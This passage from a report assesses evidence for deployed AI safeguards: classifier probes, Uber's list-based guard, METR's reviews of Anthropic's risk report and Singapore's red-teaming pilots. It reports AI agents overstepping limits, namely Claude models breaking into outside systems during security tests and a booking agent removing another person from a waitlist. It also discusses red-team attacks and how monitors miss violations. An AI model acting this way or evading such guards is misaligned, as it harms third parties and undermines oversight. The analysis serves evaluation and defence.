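Kramár and colleagues got their lowest error rate when Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 8% of cases and the probe classified the rest. Sending Flash more cases raised the error rate, because the probe correctly classified some prompts that Flash got wrong. The larger and more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every cost.

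The probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as a prompted language model, though an outside team that has to run a sidecar would save much less. Kramár and colleagues report that the cascade costs about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. That seems too low if 8% of prompts go to Flash, which would suggest about one-twelfth unless those prompts are much shorter than average. An appendix to their paper gives the share as about 3%, which fits the cost figure better. The saving is large in either case, but a team drawing up a budget should measure the share on its own traffic. The evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash alone is weaker, because the confidence intervals overlap.

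Suppose the retailer put a probe in front of its policy-reading guard, and the probe's scores were uncertain for 8% of the 100,000 monthly replies. The guard would read those 8,000 replies, and the other 92,000 would avoid the extra delay. But if the probe confidently gave a low score to every improper promise written in French, the guard would never check those replies. The engineers would therefore have to label a random sample of the replies that the probe passed, as well as those with uncertain scores.

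### Rakuten's filter for personal data

Rakuten's filter removes personal details from messages to its AI agents before further processing. Goodfire and Rakuten staff wrote the 2025 report on the project. Its main result was that SAE probes did better than probes on raw activations, contrary to most earlier experiments.

The system splits each message into overlapping sections of up to 128 tokens, and the sidecar model, Llama 3.1 8B, processes them. The team tested the probes on three sets: invented messages like those in the training data, a mixture that included invented messages made to look more like Rakuten's traffic, and real messages in English and Japanese.

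The team counted whole items, such as a complete address, in two ways. For an exact match, the probe had to identify the item's first and last tokens correctly. For a partial match, it had to flag at least half of the item's tokens as any kind of personal data. A probe that found the street and house number but missed the town might therefore get a partial match but not an exact one.

The SAE probes had the highest recall on real messages. The gap was largest with ordinary raw-activation probes, whose recall fell much more when they were tested on real messages instead of invented ones. Attention probes came closer but still had lower recall, even after the team tried many settings and several designs.

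However, the SAE probes did not beat the fine-tuned baseline, DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model that the team had trained for the same task. DeBERTa equaled the probes on exact matches and did better on partial ones. Goodfire accepts that a fine-tuned model is sometimes the better choice, but argues that a team already running a sidecar can add another detector with little training and almost no extra computing. Teaching a fine-tuned model a new rule risks making it worse at the old ones, and the alternative is to run a second model. This is a good argument for a company with 20 rules to enforce, but it is weaker for the retailer, which has only one.

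The SAE probe achieved an F1 score of 96% at finding personal data, compared with 51% for the same Llama model when prompted to do the task. The probe had learned from labelled examples, while the prompted model had only instructions. The result shows that a small model's activations can contain information that prompting fails to bring out, but it is not evidence that an SAE is better than other trained detectors. Goodfire also doesn't specify which test set produced the 96% or how many real messages the team used, and the score would mean much less if the test messages were invented.

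The probe cost about a tenth as much as a GPT-5 Mini judge and about one five-hundredth as much as a Claude Opus 4.1 judge. Both judges performed about as well as the probe. The saving comes from the small sidecar, so a probe on raw activations would save the same amount.

Goodfire offers four possible reasons why its results differ from earlier ones:

- The change from invented to real messages may have been larger than the changes in other experiments.
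- Its SAE had eight features for every activation, while most earlier ones had 32. A larger SAE may split one concept among several features, which makes it harder to train a reliable probe on little data.
- The probes classified single tokens, while the two main earlier comparisons classified whole prompts.
- Much of the text was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support.

Goodfire's further tests give some support to the last reason, because the SAE probes did not beat the raw-activation probes on English-only data. The explanation about size looks weaker, because the SAE in the Japanese-only test had 32 features per activation and its probes still did better. Neither result is decisive, since these tests used data like the training data and the Japanese one used a different version of Llama. But a retailer whose customers write in English may not see the same gain.

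Goodfire sold the platform behind the project, and its marketing is less careful than its research. Its customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, advertises "best-in-class recall" without mentioning the fine-tuned model that matched or beat the probes. It also puts the saving at 15 to 500 times, while the research report puts it at 10 to 500. The 44 million in the title is the number of monthly users Rakuten has in Japan, which does not show how many messages the filter checks.

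The tests on real messages and the cost figures support level 6 for detecting personal data in English and Japanese. Rakuten put the probes into live service, but a level 7 claim about recall would need an error rate from after the launch, and neither account gives one.

### Uber's lists of allowed and blocked requests

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses with several customer-facing agents. Like most guards, it looks for harmful content, but it also checks whether a message is relevant to the agent's job. For example, a ride-booking assistant shouldn't give medical advice, even if the advice is harmless.

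Each agent has a written list of requests and replies to allow and another of those to reject. The guard is Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It receives the lists along with a message and answers with a single token, allow or block. It checks the customer's request before the agent sees it, and the agent's reply before the customer does. Because the lists are plain text, this is the kind of policy-reading guard that would suit the retailer, except that it doesn't write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

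A language model drafts the first list of allowed requests from the agent's code and product documents. The guard then runs in shadow mode on live traffic so that engineers can see which legitimate requests the list omits. A central list of known attacks applies to every agent, so adding an attack discovered against one helps protect them all.

Uber revises the lists continually instead of retraining the model. Engineers copy the current lists, edit the copy and test it on three collections: clear-cut cases, attacks and samples of real traffic. They keep the examples that prompted a change separate from those used to test it. If the new version meets limits set in advance and a reviewer approves it, it runs in shadow beside the old one and then makes real decisions for a small part of the traffic. The old version stays in place in case anything goes wrong.

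The guard has to be fast because every message waits for it. The instructions and lists make up about 93% of the text it reads and stay the same between checks, so the server processes them once and stores the result. On a single processor handling up to 50 checks a second, 90% of checks finished within about 61 milliseconds, not counting network delays. Models that Uber used through OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces couldn't reliably meet its 100-millisecond limit.

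Uber also tried a kind of cascade, in which a text-similarity search settled the clear cases and a language model decided the rest. It performed well, but engineers would have had to maintain two systems and a collection of examples for every agent. A cascade saves the most time or money when the second stage is slow or expensive, and Uber had already made its language model fast.

Smaller models rejected too many legitimate customer requests. The smallest approved 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, depending on the test set, while the chosen model approved 99% to 100%. But the chosen model let through 15% of a general set of attacks, compared with 7% for one smaller model.

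Pal and colleagues also built a benchmark of 2,180 messages. They compared versions of the guard on 2,000 of them, about half of which were violations.

| What the guard received | Accuracy | Violations let through | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| The allowed list | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| The allowed list after one revision | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
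| The blocked list only | 71.2% | 49.0% | 8.7% |
| Both lists | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary requests that belonged to some other agent, such as asking a banking assistant to book a hotel. The guard caught 57.3% of messages outside the agent's job when given only a general description, and 93.5% when given the revised allowed list. The blocked list alone caught 14.5%, because no list can cover everything outside that job. The engineers revised the allowed list after studying errors on the same messages, which could have inflated the score. But when they split the benchmark in half, revised the list on one half and tested it on the other, accuracy was 96.0%.

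These figures don't describe the guard that Uber's customers encounter. The 95.9% comes from a version with only an allowed list, while the live system also uses a blocked list. On the benchmark, adding the blocked list more than doubled the share of legitimate messages that the guard rejected. The benchmark's agents handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. Language models or templates produced most of the benchmark's messages.

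### Counting misses in live traffic

Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% and a false-allow rate below 2% in production. They don't say how many interactions these rates are based on, what period they cover, or what each is a percentage of.

The last omission matters most for false allows. On the benchmark, the equivalent figure is the share of violations that got through. If the production rate means the same thing, the guard catches over 98% of violations, which is excellent. If it means the share of all interactions, the guard could be almost worthless, because when one interaction in 100 is a violation, even a guard that approved everything would have a false-allow rate of only 1%. The first reading is more likely because it matches the benchmark's definition.

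The rate of false blocks has a gap too. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% exceeded the guard's length limit, and the system rejects such prompts without classifying them. Pal and colleagues don't explain what the agent does next. If it turns the customer away, and most of these prompts are legitimate, these rejections alone would push false blocks above 1%. If it answers anyway, the guard has not checked the request.

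Misses are harder to count than false blocks because they leave no flag in the logs. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a paper on maintaining safety classifiers, explains that a team can get reliable verdicts offline, but that getting them for every live item is impractical. Monitoring tools therefore track substitutes, such as changes in the inputs or in the classifier's scores.

Pal and colleagues recognise this and don't treat disagreement between two versions of the guard as an error rate. Instead, they have a stronger language model judge samples of live traffic without access to the guard's decisions. Reviewers then examine the cases where that model and the guard disagree, and a sample of those where they agree.

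This procedure is sensible, but the result depends on the size of the second sample. Suppose 100,000 interactions include 1,000 violations, and the guard misses 100 of them. The stronger model flags 60 of the misses. The other 40 are among the roughly 99,000 interactions that both models approved. If reviewers check 500 of those at random, they will find 0.2 misses on average, and usually none. They would then put the miss rate at about 6% (60 out of 960) when it is really 10%. Yang's tests of LLM judges showed that two language models often miss the same violations, so the number that both miss could be large. Uber has not published the size of its samples.

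The retailer can also find misses through complaints. A customer who was promised a refund and doesn't get one will probably complain, and staff can trace the complaint to the chat. They won't find every improper promise this way, but they can find some that both models approved.

Uber also tested the guard against language models acting as attackers, some of which had the guard's exact list of allowed requests. In the worst case, the guard blocked over 85% of attacks. However, the attacking models refused to write between 17% and 71% of their opening attacks, so people willing to write them might succeed more often. The guard also checks each message without the earlier conversation, so it may not catch a customer who bargains over many messages. Pal and colleagues plan to change this.

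Uber is an outside team whose guard makes real decisions on live traffic, and every revision has to meet limits set in advance. These facts satisfy most of the requirements for level 8, but the published evidence supports level 7 because Pal and colleagues do not give the limits on errors or enough detail to check the error rates. The retailer could copy Uber's procedure, but it would still need to do a shadow run of its own to support its claim.

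### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

None of the three accounts mentions an outside check of its figures. Anthropic has let outsiders check its claims about risk, and the result shows how much a reader can miss by relying on a company's public account.

In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low. It supports this conclusion with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known problems. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors the models its own staff use.

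In October, the evaluation organisation METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, and these made the monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

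The reviewers accepted the conclusion but lost confidence in part of the argument for it. This matters because limited ability makes a model safe only temporarily. The next model may be more capable, and safety would then depend more on the same monitoring. An engineer who read only the public version might have copied the monitoring, believing it was the main protection.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The reviewers read about the monitoring but did not test it, so the review gives no miss rate.

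METR had more access for a second review, which covered the risks from AI that automates AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees with Anthropic that the risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Readers therefore can't check that evidence for themselves and have to trust METR's judgement, though this is an improvement on having to trust Anthropic's.

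Even preparing for a review can uncover mistakes. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some relevant transcripts. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR, and those transcripts contained a fourth incident.

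Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts with a form of cascade. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. As with the Gemini cascade, the second stage could not catch anything the first had missed.

### Failures that go unreported

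A deployed safeguard can also fail for months without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger, points out that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons. After finding the gap, the company raised its past estimate of the risk.

As with the study app's probe, staff may assume that no alerts from a guard means no violations. The retailer could send a few known violations to the live guard every day and alert an engineer if it misses one. This would detect a guard that has stopped working, but not one that has slowly become less accurate.

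Anthropic disclosed its gap in a long report about risk, but a company that tries a guard and abandons it has little reason to write anything. Suppose 12 companies try one, and it works for four of them. If three of those four publish their results and the eight failures go unreported, readers will see three successes and no failures, although two-thirds of the attempts failed. The accounts from Google, Rakuten and Uber are good evidence that safeguards of these kinds can go into service, but they don't show how often companies that try one succeed.

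Companies also choose which numbers to publish about their successes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) complains that AI companies don't make structured, standardised safety claims that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute. She is writing about the loss of human control over AI, but a false-allow rate with no stated denominator has the same problem on a smaller scale. Before starting a pilot, the retailer and its supplier could agree in writing which error rates they will measure, how they will sample the traffic, and that both will keep the results even if the pilot fails.

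Selective reporting also affects level 9, which requires continued use in more than one outside organisation. Two satisfied customers are much weaker evidence if ten others have switched the guard off. Before signing a contract, the retailer should ask the supplier how many customers have stopped using the guard, and try to speak to one.

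## Outside trials and practitioners' accounts

An organised trial can reduce this kind of selection, because the organiser knows who is taking part before anyone knows the results. Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran such a trial in 2025, called the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It paired organisations that had built applications on language models with specialist testing firms. The foundation described how the pairs worked but deliberately didn't ask for the test results. The trial therefore provides good evidence of how outside teams test their systems, but almost none of how well their safeguards work.

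### Seventeen applications in Singapore

The pilot matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. About half were in Singapore, and the rest were in eight other countries and territories. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, a bank's tool for drafting emails to wealthy clients, and Changi Airport's public chatbot. Sixteen of the 17 were live, although seven of those were still in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve had a human in the loop, and only five served customers or the public. The retailer's agent, which answers customers directly, would have been in the minority both for serving customers and for having no human in the loop.

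Each deployer chose the risks that worried it most. Testers checked accuracy in 15 cases, and content safety and compliance with application-specific rules in nine cases each. They tested security and data disclosure in only three cases each. These priorities make sense for internal tools that summarise documents, but they make the pilot less useful to a team that expects hostile users.

| Method | What the testers did | Applications |
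|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Generated unusual but not hostile requests | 10 |
| Purpose-built test data | Used past records or invented examples for that application | 9 |
| Red-teaming | Tried to provoke failures | 7 |
| Standard benchmarks | Ran a fixed, general set of prompts | 5 |

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, because deciding what to test took up much of their time. Even if 300 independent cases all pass, they rule out only failure rates above about 1%. Many of the exercises took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which a retailer could probably manage.

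Some of the testers' advice needs checking. In a guest article in the foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure that occurs in 0.01% of responses with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts. The zero-failure formula gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is only about 63%.

### Test data, judges and experts

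Finding suitable test data was the most common difficulty, reported by 13 of the 17 pairs. Changi General Hospital had years of patients' records, but somebody had to label them before a program could use them. Other teams had no usable records and invented examples. For Changi Airport, Guardrails AI and the airport's staff described typical users, and Guardrails AI then had a language model write large numbers of questions for those users. The retailer's shortage of labelled violations is therefore normal, and it should budget for the labelling.

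Testers used LLM judges in 13 or 14 cases and human reviewers in about as many (the foundation's table and text differ by one on both counts). Most testers who used LLM judges compared the judges' verdicts with people's, but the foundation doesn't give the judges' error rates. A partner at the accounting firm PwC, one of the testers, warns that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, though PwC had not seen this in its own assessments. Yang's tests, in which two LLM judges often missed the same actions, are a reason to check for this bias anyway.

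Some checks didn't need a person or model to judge the output. The hospital's application extracts facts from medical reports and recommends follow-up examinations according to a published guideline. At first the hospital checked only the final output. The testing firm SoftServe added two tests that used ordinary code. One compared the extracted facts with an expert's list, and the other ran those facts through the guideline's decision tree and compared the result with the application's recommendations. The retailer could similarly use a program to work out from the order date whether the policy allowed a refund, then compare the result with what the agent told the customer. A person or a model would still have to decide whether the agent's reply amounted to a promise.

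Experts also had to define what the numbers meant. A common measure called "faithfulness" can count statements that the source documents support, or statements that the documents don't contradict. If the retailer's policy doesn't mention opened cosmetics and the agent promises to refund some, the promise fails the first version of the measure but passes the second. An engineer who picked a ready-made measure by its name could easily choose the wrong one. The foundation found that teams accepted the need for experts but underestimated how much of the experts' time the work would take.

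Testing can also interfere with the system under test. The AI Verify Foundation's *Vulcan x High Tech Manufacturing Firm* (2025), a case study from the pilot, reports that the participants did not anticipate how sending many test messages would affect the protections against floods of traffic. A test message blocked by these protections does not count as a failed attack. The case study also warns that guardrails that pass in English can fail in Chinese.

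### What the sandbox has published

The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), each engagement lasts up to three months and ends in a published case study or report. The rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keep test results confidential between deployer and tester. Participants publish their methods and difficulties in a set format and receive no certificate. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to take part, but readers don't get the failure rates they would need to compare safeguards.

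By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications, probably including the pilot's 17. The AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026) lists 13 new case studies, including a hiring agent, a chatbot that gives junior doctors clinical guidance, and a retailer's customer-service chatbot that answers only from approved company FAQs.

One of the case studies, *Jingjai*, is unusually detailed. Jingjai is a chatbot that answers questions about insurance and benefits for staff at the technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank. The testing firm Vulcan combined 11 threats, 29 attack techniques and four forms of language (Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters) to produce 1,276 test cases. Vulcan also repeated identical attacks in separate sessions.

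Attacks in Thai succeeded slightly more often than attacks in English. Vulcan doesn't publish the rates and acknowledges that the sample was limited, so the difference could be due to chance. Attacks in Romanised Thai succeeded less often, but only because the chatbot didn't fully understand them. Vulcan had run a preliminary test of whether the chatbot could handle all four forms, but that test was evidently too easy. A retailer that sees few successful attacks in some language should first check whether its agent can answer ordinary questions in that language.

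Vulcan found that the chatbot, which is supposed to give facts without advice, named particular shares when a tester asked in Thai which ones to buy. It also began to describe its internal workings to another tester. Vulcan sells guardrails, so it benefits from finding faults, but the case study reproduces parts of both replies. The work took fewer than three people at Vulcan about two weeks, and two people at the bank's technology arm were involved for about four weeks.

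This evidence raises the level for red-teaming as a way of finding faults. Microsoft's account of its own red team supported only level 5, partly because it gave no costs. Vulcan worked on another organisation's application, showed faults and reported the staff time, which is enough for level 6 if the team hires specialists. *Jingjai* gives no success rates, so it can't raise the level for any claim that a safeguard resists attack.

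The sandbox could also help show whether two teams find the same faults. The Malaysian company Fourtitude had AIDX test a customer-service chatbot during the pilot, and later had Dynamo AI test one in the sandbox. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026* (2025) reports that the main lesson from the second test was that a team can't copy guardrails from one context to another. If both firms tested the same chatbot, it would be useful to compare the faults they found, but their lists are private.

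### Safeguards that practitioners recommend and use

Companies that volunteer for a testing scheme are probably more careful than most. Interviews with people who use language models at work are less flattering. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres (the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks) at 17 organisations. The participants described how they used language models, or would like to, and suggested ways to limit the risks.

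| Safeguard | Who recommended it | What participants reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval from trusted documents | Nearly all | One reported using it |
| Further training on security data | Participants generally | None had done it |
| Hosting the model privately | Almost all | 19 of 25 used commercial cloud services |
| A second model to check the first | Some | Nobody described one in use |
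| Human review of outputs | Most | Normal practice, though a few didn't always check |

Retrieval software finds relevant passages in trusted documents and gives them to the model with the question, which should make invented answers less likely. The clearest example in use was an assistant that trains new staff, so it wasn't protecting any decision about an attack. The count of one may be slightly low, because another participant described a knowledge base that junior staff search through a language model, which sounds much the same.

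Participants only imagined using a second model to check the first, and this is the closest item on the list to a classifier guard. They left out other safeguards because they lacked the data and expertise to train a model, and because connecting one to customers' many incompatible systems was hard.

Participants relied on human review more than any other safeguard, and it was also the one that worried them most. Over-reliance on the tool received the highest risk rating in almost all the interviews. One manager said that if the tool works well, people might skip a check because that's easier, and then skip it again. Participants also blamed tiredness, time pressure and models' persuasive explanations of wrong answers. The retailer's staff would face similar conditions when reading 600 flagged replies a month, most of them harmless. The retailer could mix some known violations into their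 queue and count how many they catch.

These are self-reports, and Thurner and colleagues note that participants may have hidden unauthorised use of language models or exaggerated how carefully they check outputs. That bias would make safeguards look more common than they are, so it can't explain the gap between recommendation and use. The participants had volunteered for a study about language models, and about two-fifths came through the researchers' contacts. People less interested in the subject may well have fewer safeguards, but they may also use the models for fewer tasks.

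The gap is therefore believable, but these interviews aren't a reliable measure of its size. One participant in 25 doesn't mean that 4% of security teams use retrieval, because the sample wasn't random. The researchers also didn't ask everyone about the same list of safeguards, so a participant may have used one without mentioning it. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, and some of these teams have probably changed their tools since.

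### Why companies keep people in charge of agents

Software companies reported a similar dependence on human review. *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) is based on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies about AI in software development. In seven companies, the most advanced tool in regular use was an assistant that helps with tasks such as writing code. Four used agents for limited tasks such as reviewing code, and one used several agents together. Four of the 12 companies had built or tried something more advanced but had not made it part of their normal work.

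The participants described four barriers:

- Relevant information was scattered across the company, or there was too much for an agent to use at once.
- Models did badly on the company's own programming languages, terms and hardware.
- Outputs varied, and tests couldn't establish that an output did what people had intended.
- Confidential data couldn't leave the premises, which often meant using a smaller, weaker model.

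One company in a safety-regulated industry built agents that assessed the severity of possible malfunctions and drafted safety requirements. It couldn't use them for safety work because nobody could document the limits of their behaviour. A participant explained that engineers in such fields have to know a tool's weaknesses before they use it. Like the education projects that Legara and colleagues studied, the company had working technology but no accepted way to deploy it.

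A guard or probe could take over some of the checking, but these companies would ask the same question about the guard, and they couldn't answer it with a vendor's benchmark score. Another company wanted its suppliers to keep old model versions available so it could reproduce earlier results. The retailer should want this too, because it needs time to re-test its safeguards before the supplier withdraws the old model.

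Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues recruited through professional networks, which favoured people who already knew about AI, and seven of the 12 companies had more than 1,000 employees. Smaller firms may face different barriers, such as having no reviewers. The study is good evidence that these four barriers exist and that capable companies have not removed them. It doesn't measure how common the barriers are, and neither interview study measures how many organisations run guards, probes or red-teaming.

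### Guidelines, accreditation and legal duties

An outside team that wants formal backing for its safeguards can start with Singapore's voluntary testing guidelines. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) reached version 1.0 in January and draws on the pilot and comments from more than 60 companies. An earlier draft covered four risks: invented information, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A promise that contradicts a returns policy might count as invented information, but the retailer would have to write that test itself.

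In October 2026, IMDA added a kit for agents. Its four steps are to identify risks, design tests, analyse the results and logs, and keep monitoring and re-testing. Under the kit, testers examine the agent's actions as well as the final result. In *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, Chee (2026) reports that a user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent exploited a weakness in the booking system to remove somebody else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place might have passed the agent.

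Participants in the pilot also asked for testers to be accredited. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* records their hope that two testers would get the same outcome from the same system. The foundation accredited its first five firms in October 2026: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that each firm's accreditation covers specific kinds of testing and lasts one year.

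The criteria in the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* cover a firm's technical competence, track record, finances and capacity. They don't include a trial in which several firms test the same system, so accreditation isn't evidence that two firms would reach the same findings. The foundation states that an accredited firm's assessment doesn't guarantee safety or cover later changes to the system. Buyers can still use accreditation to exclude firms that can only run a packaged set of prompts, if they check which kinds of testing the accreditation covers.

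International standards are at an earlier stage. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, for benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI. It is meant to make results easier to reproduce and compare, which would help with the differences in counting rules that Chouldechova and colleagues found. A supplier may already advertise certification to another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025) describes as a framework for how organisations manage AI. A certificate therefore covers the supplier's procedures and does not include a miss rate for its guard.

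Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have binding duties to manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, which one company in the pilot had built. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. A refund agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so neither date matters much to the retailer, whose legal risk comes mainly from what the agent tells customers, as in the Air Canada case.
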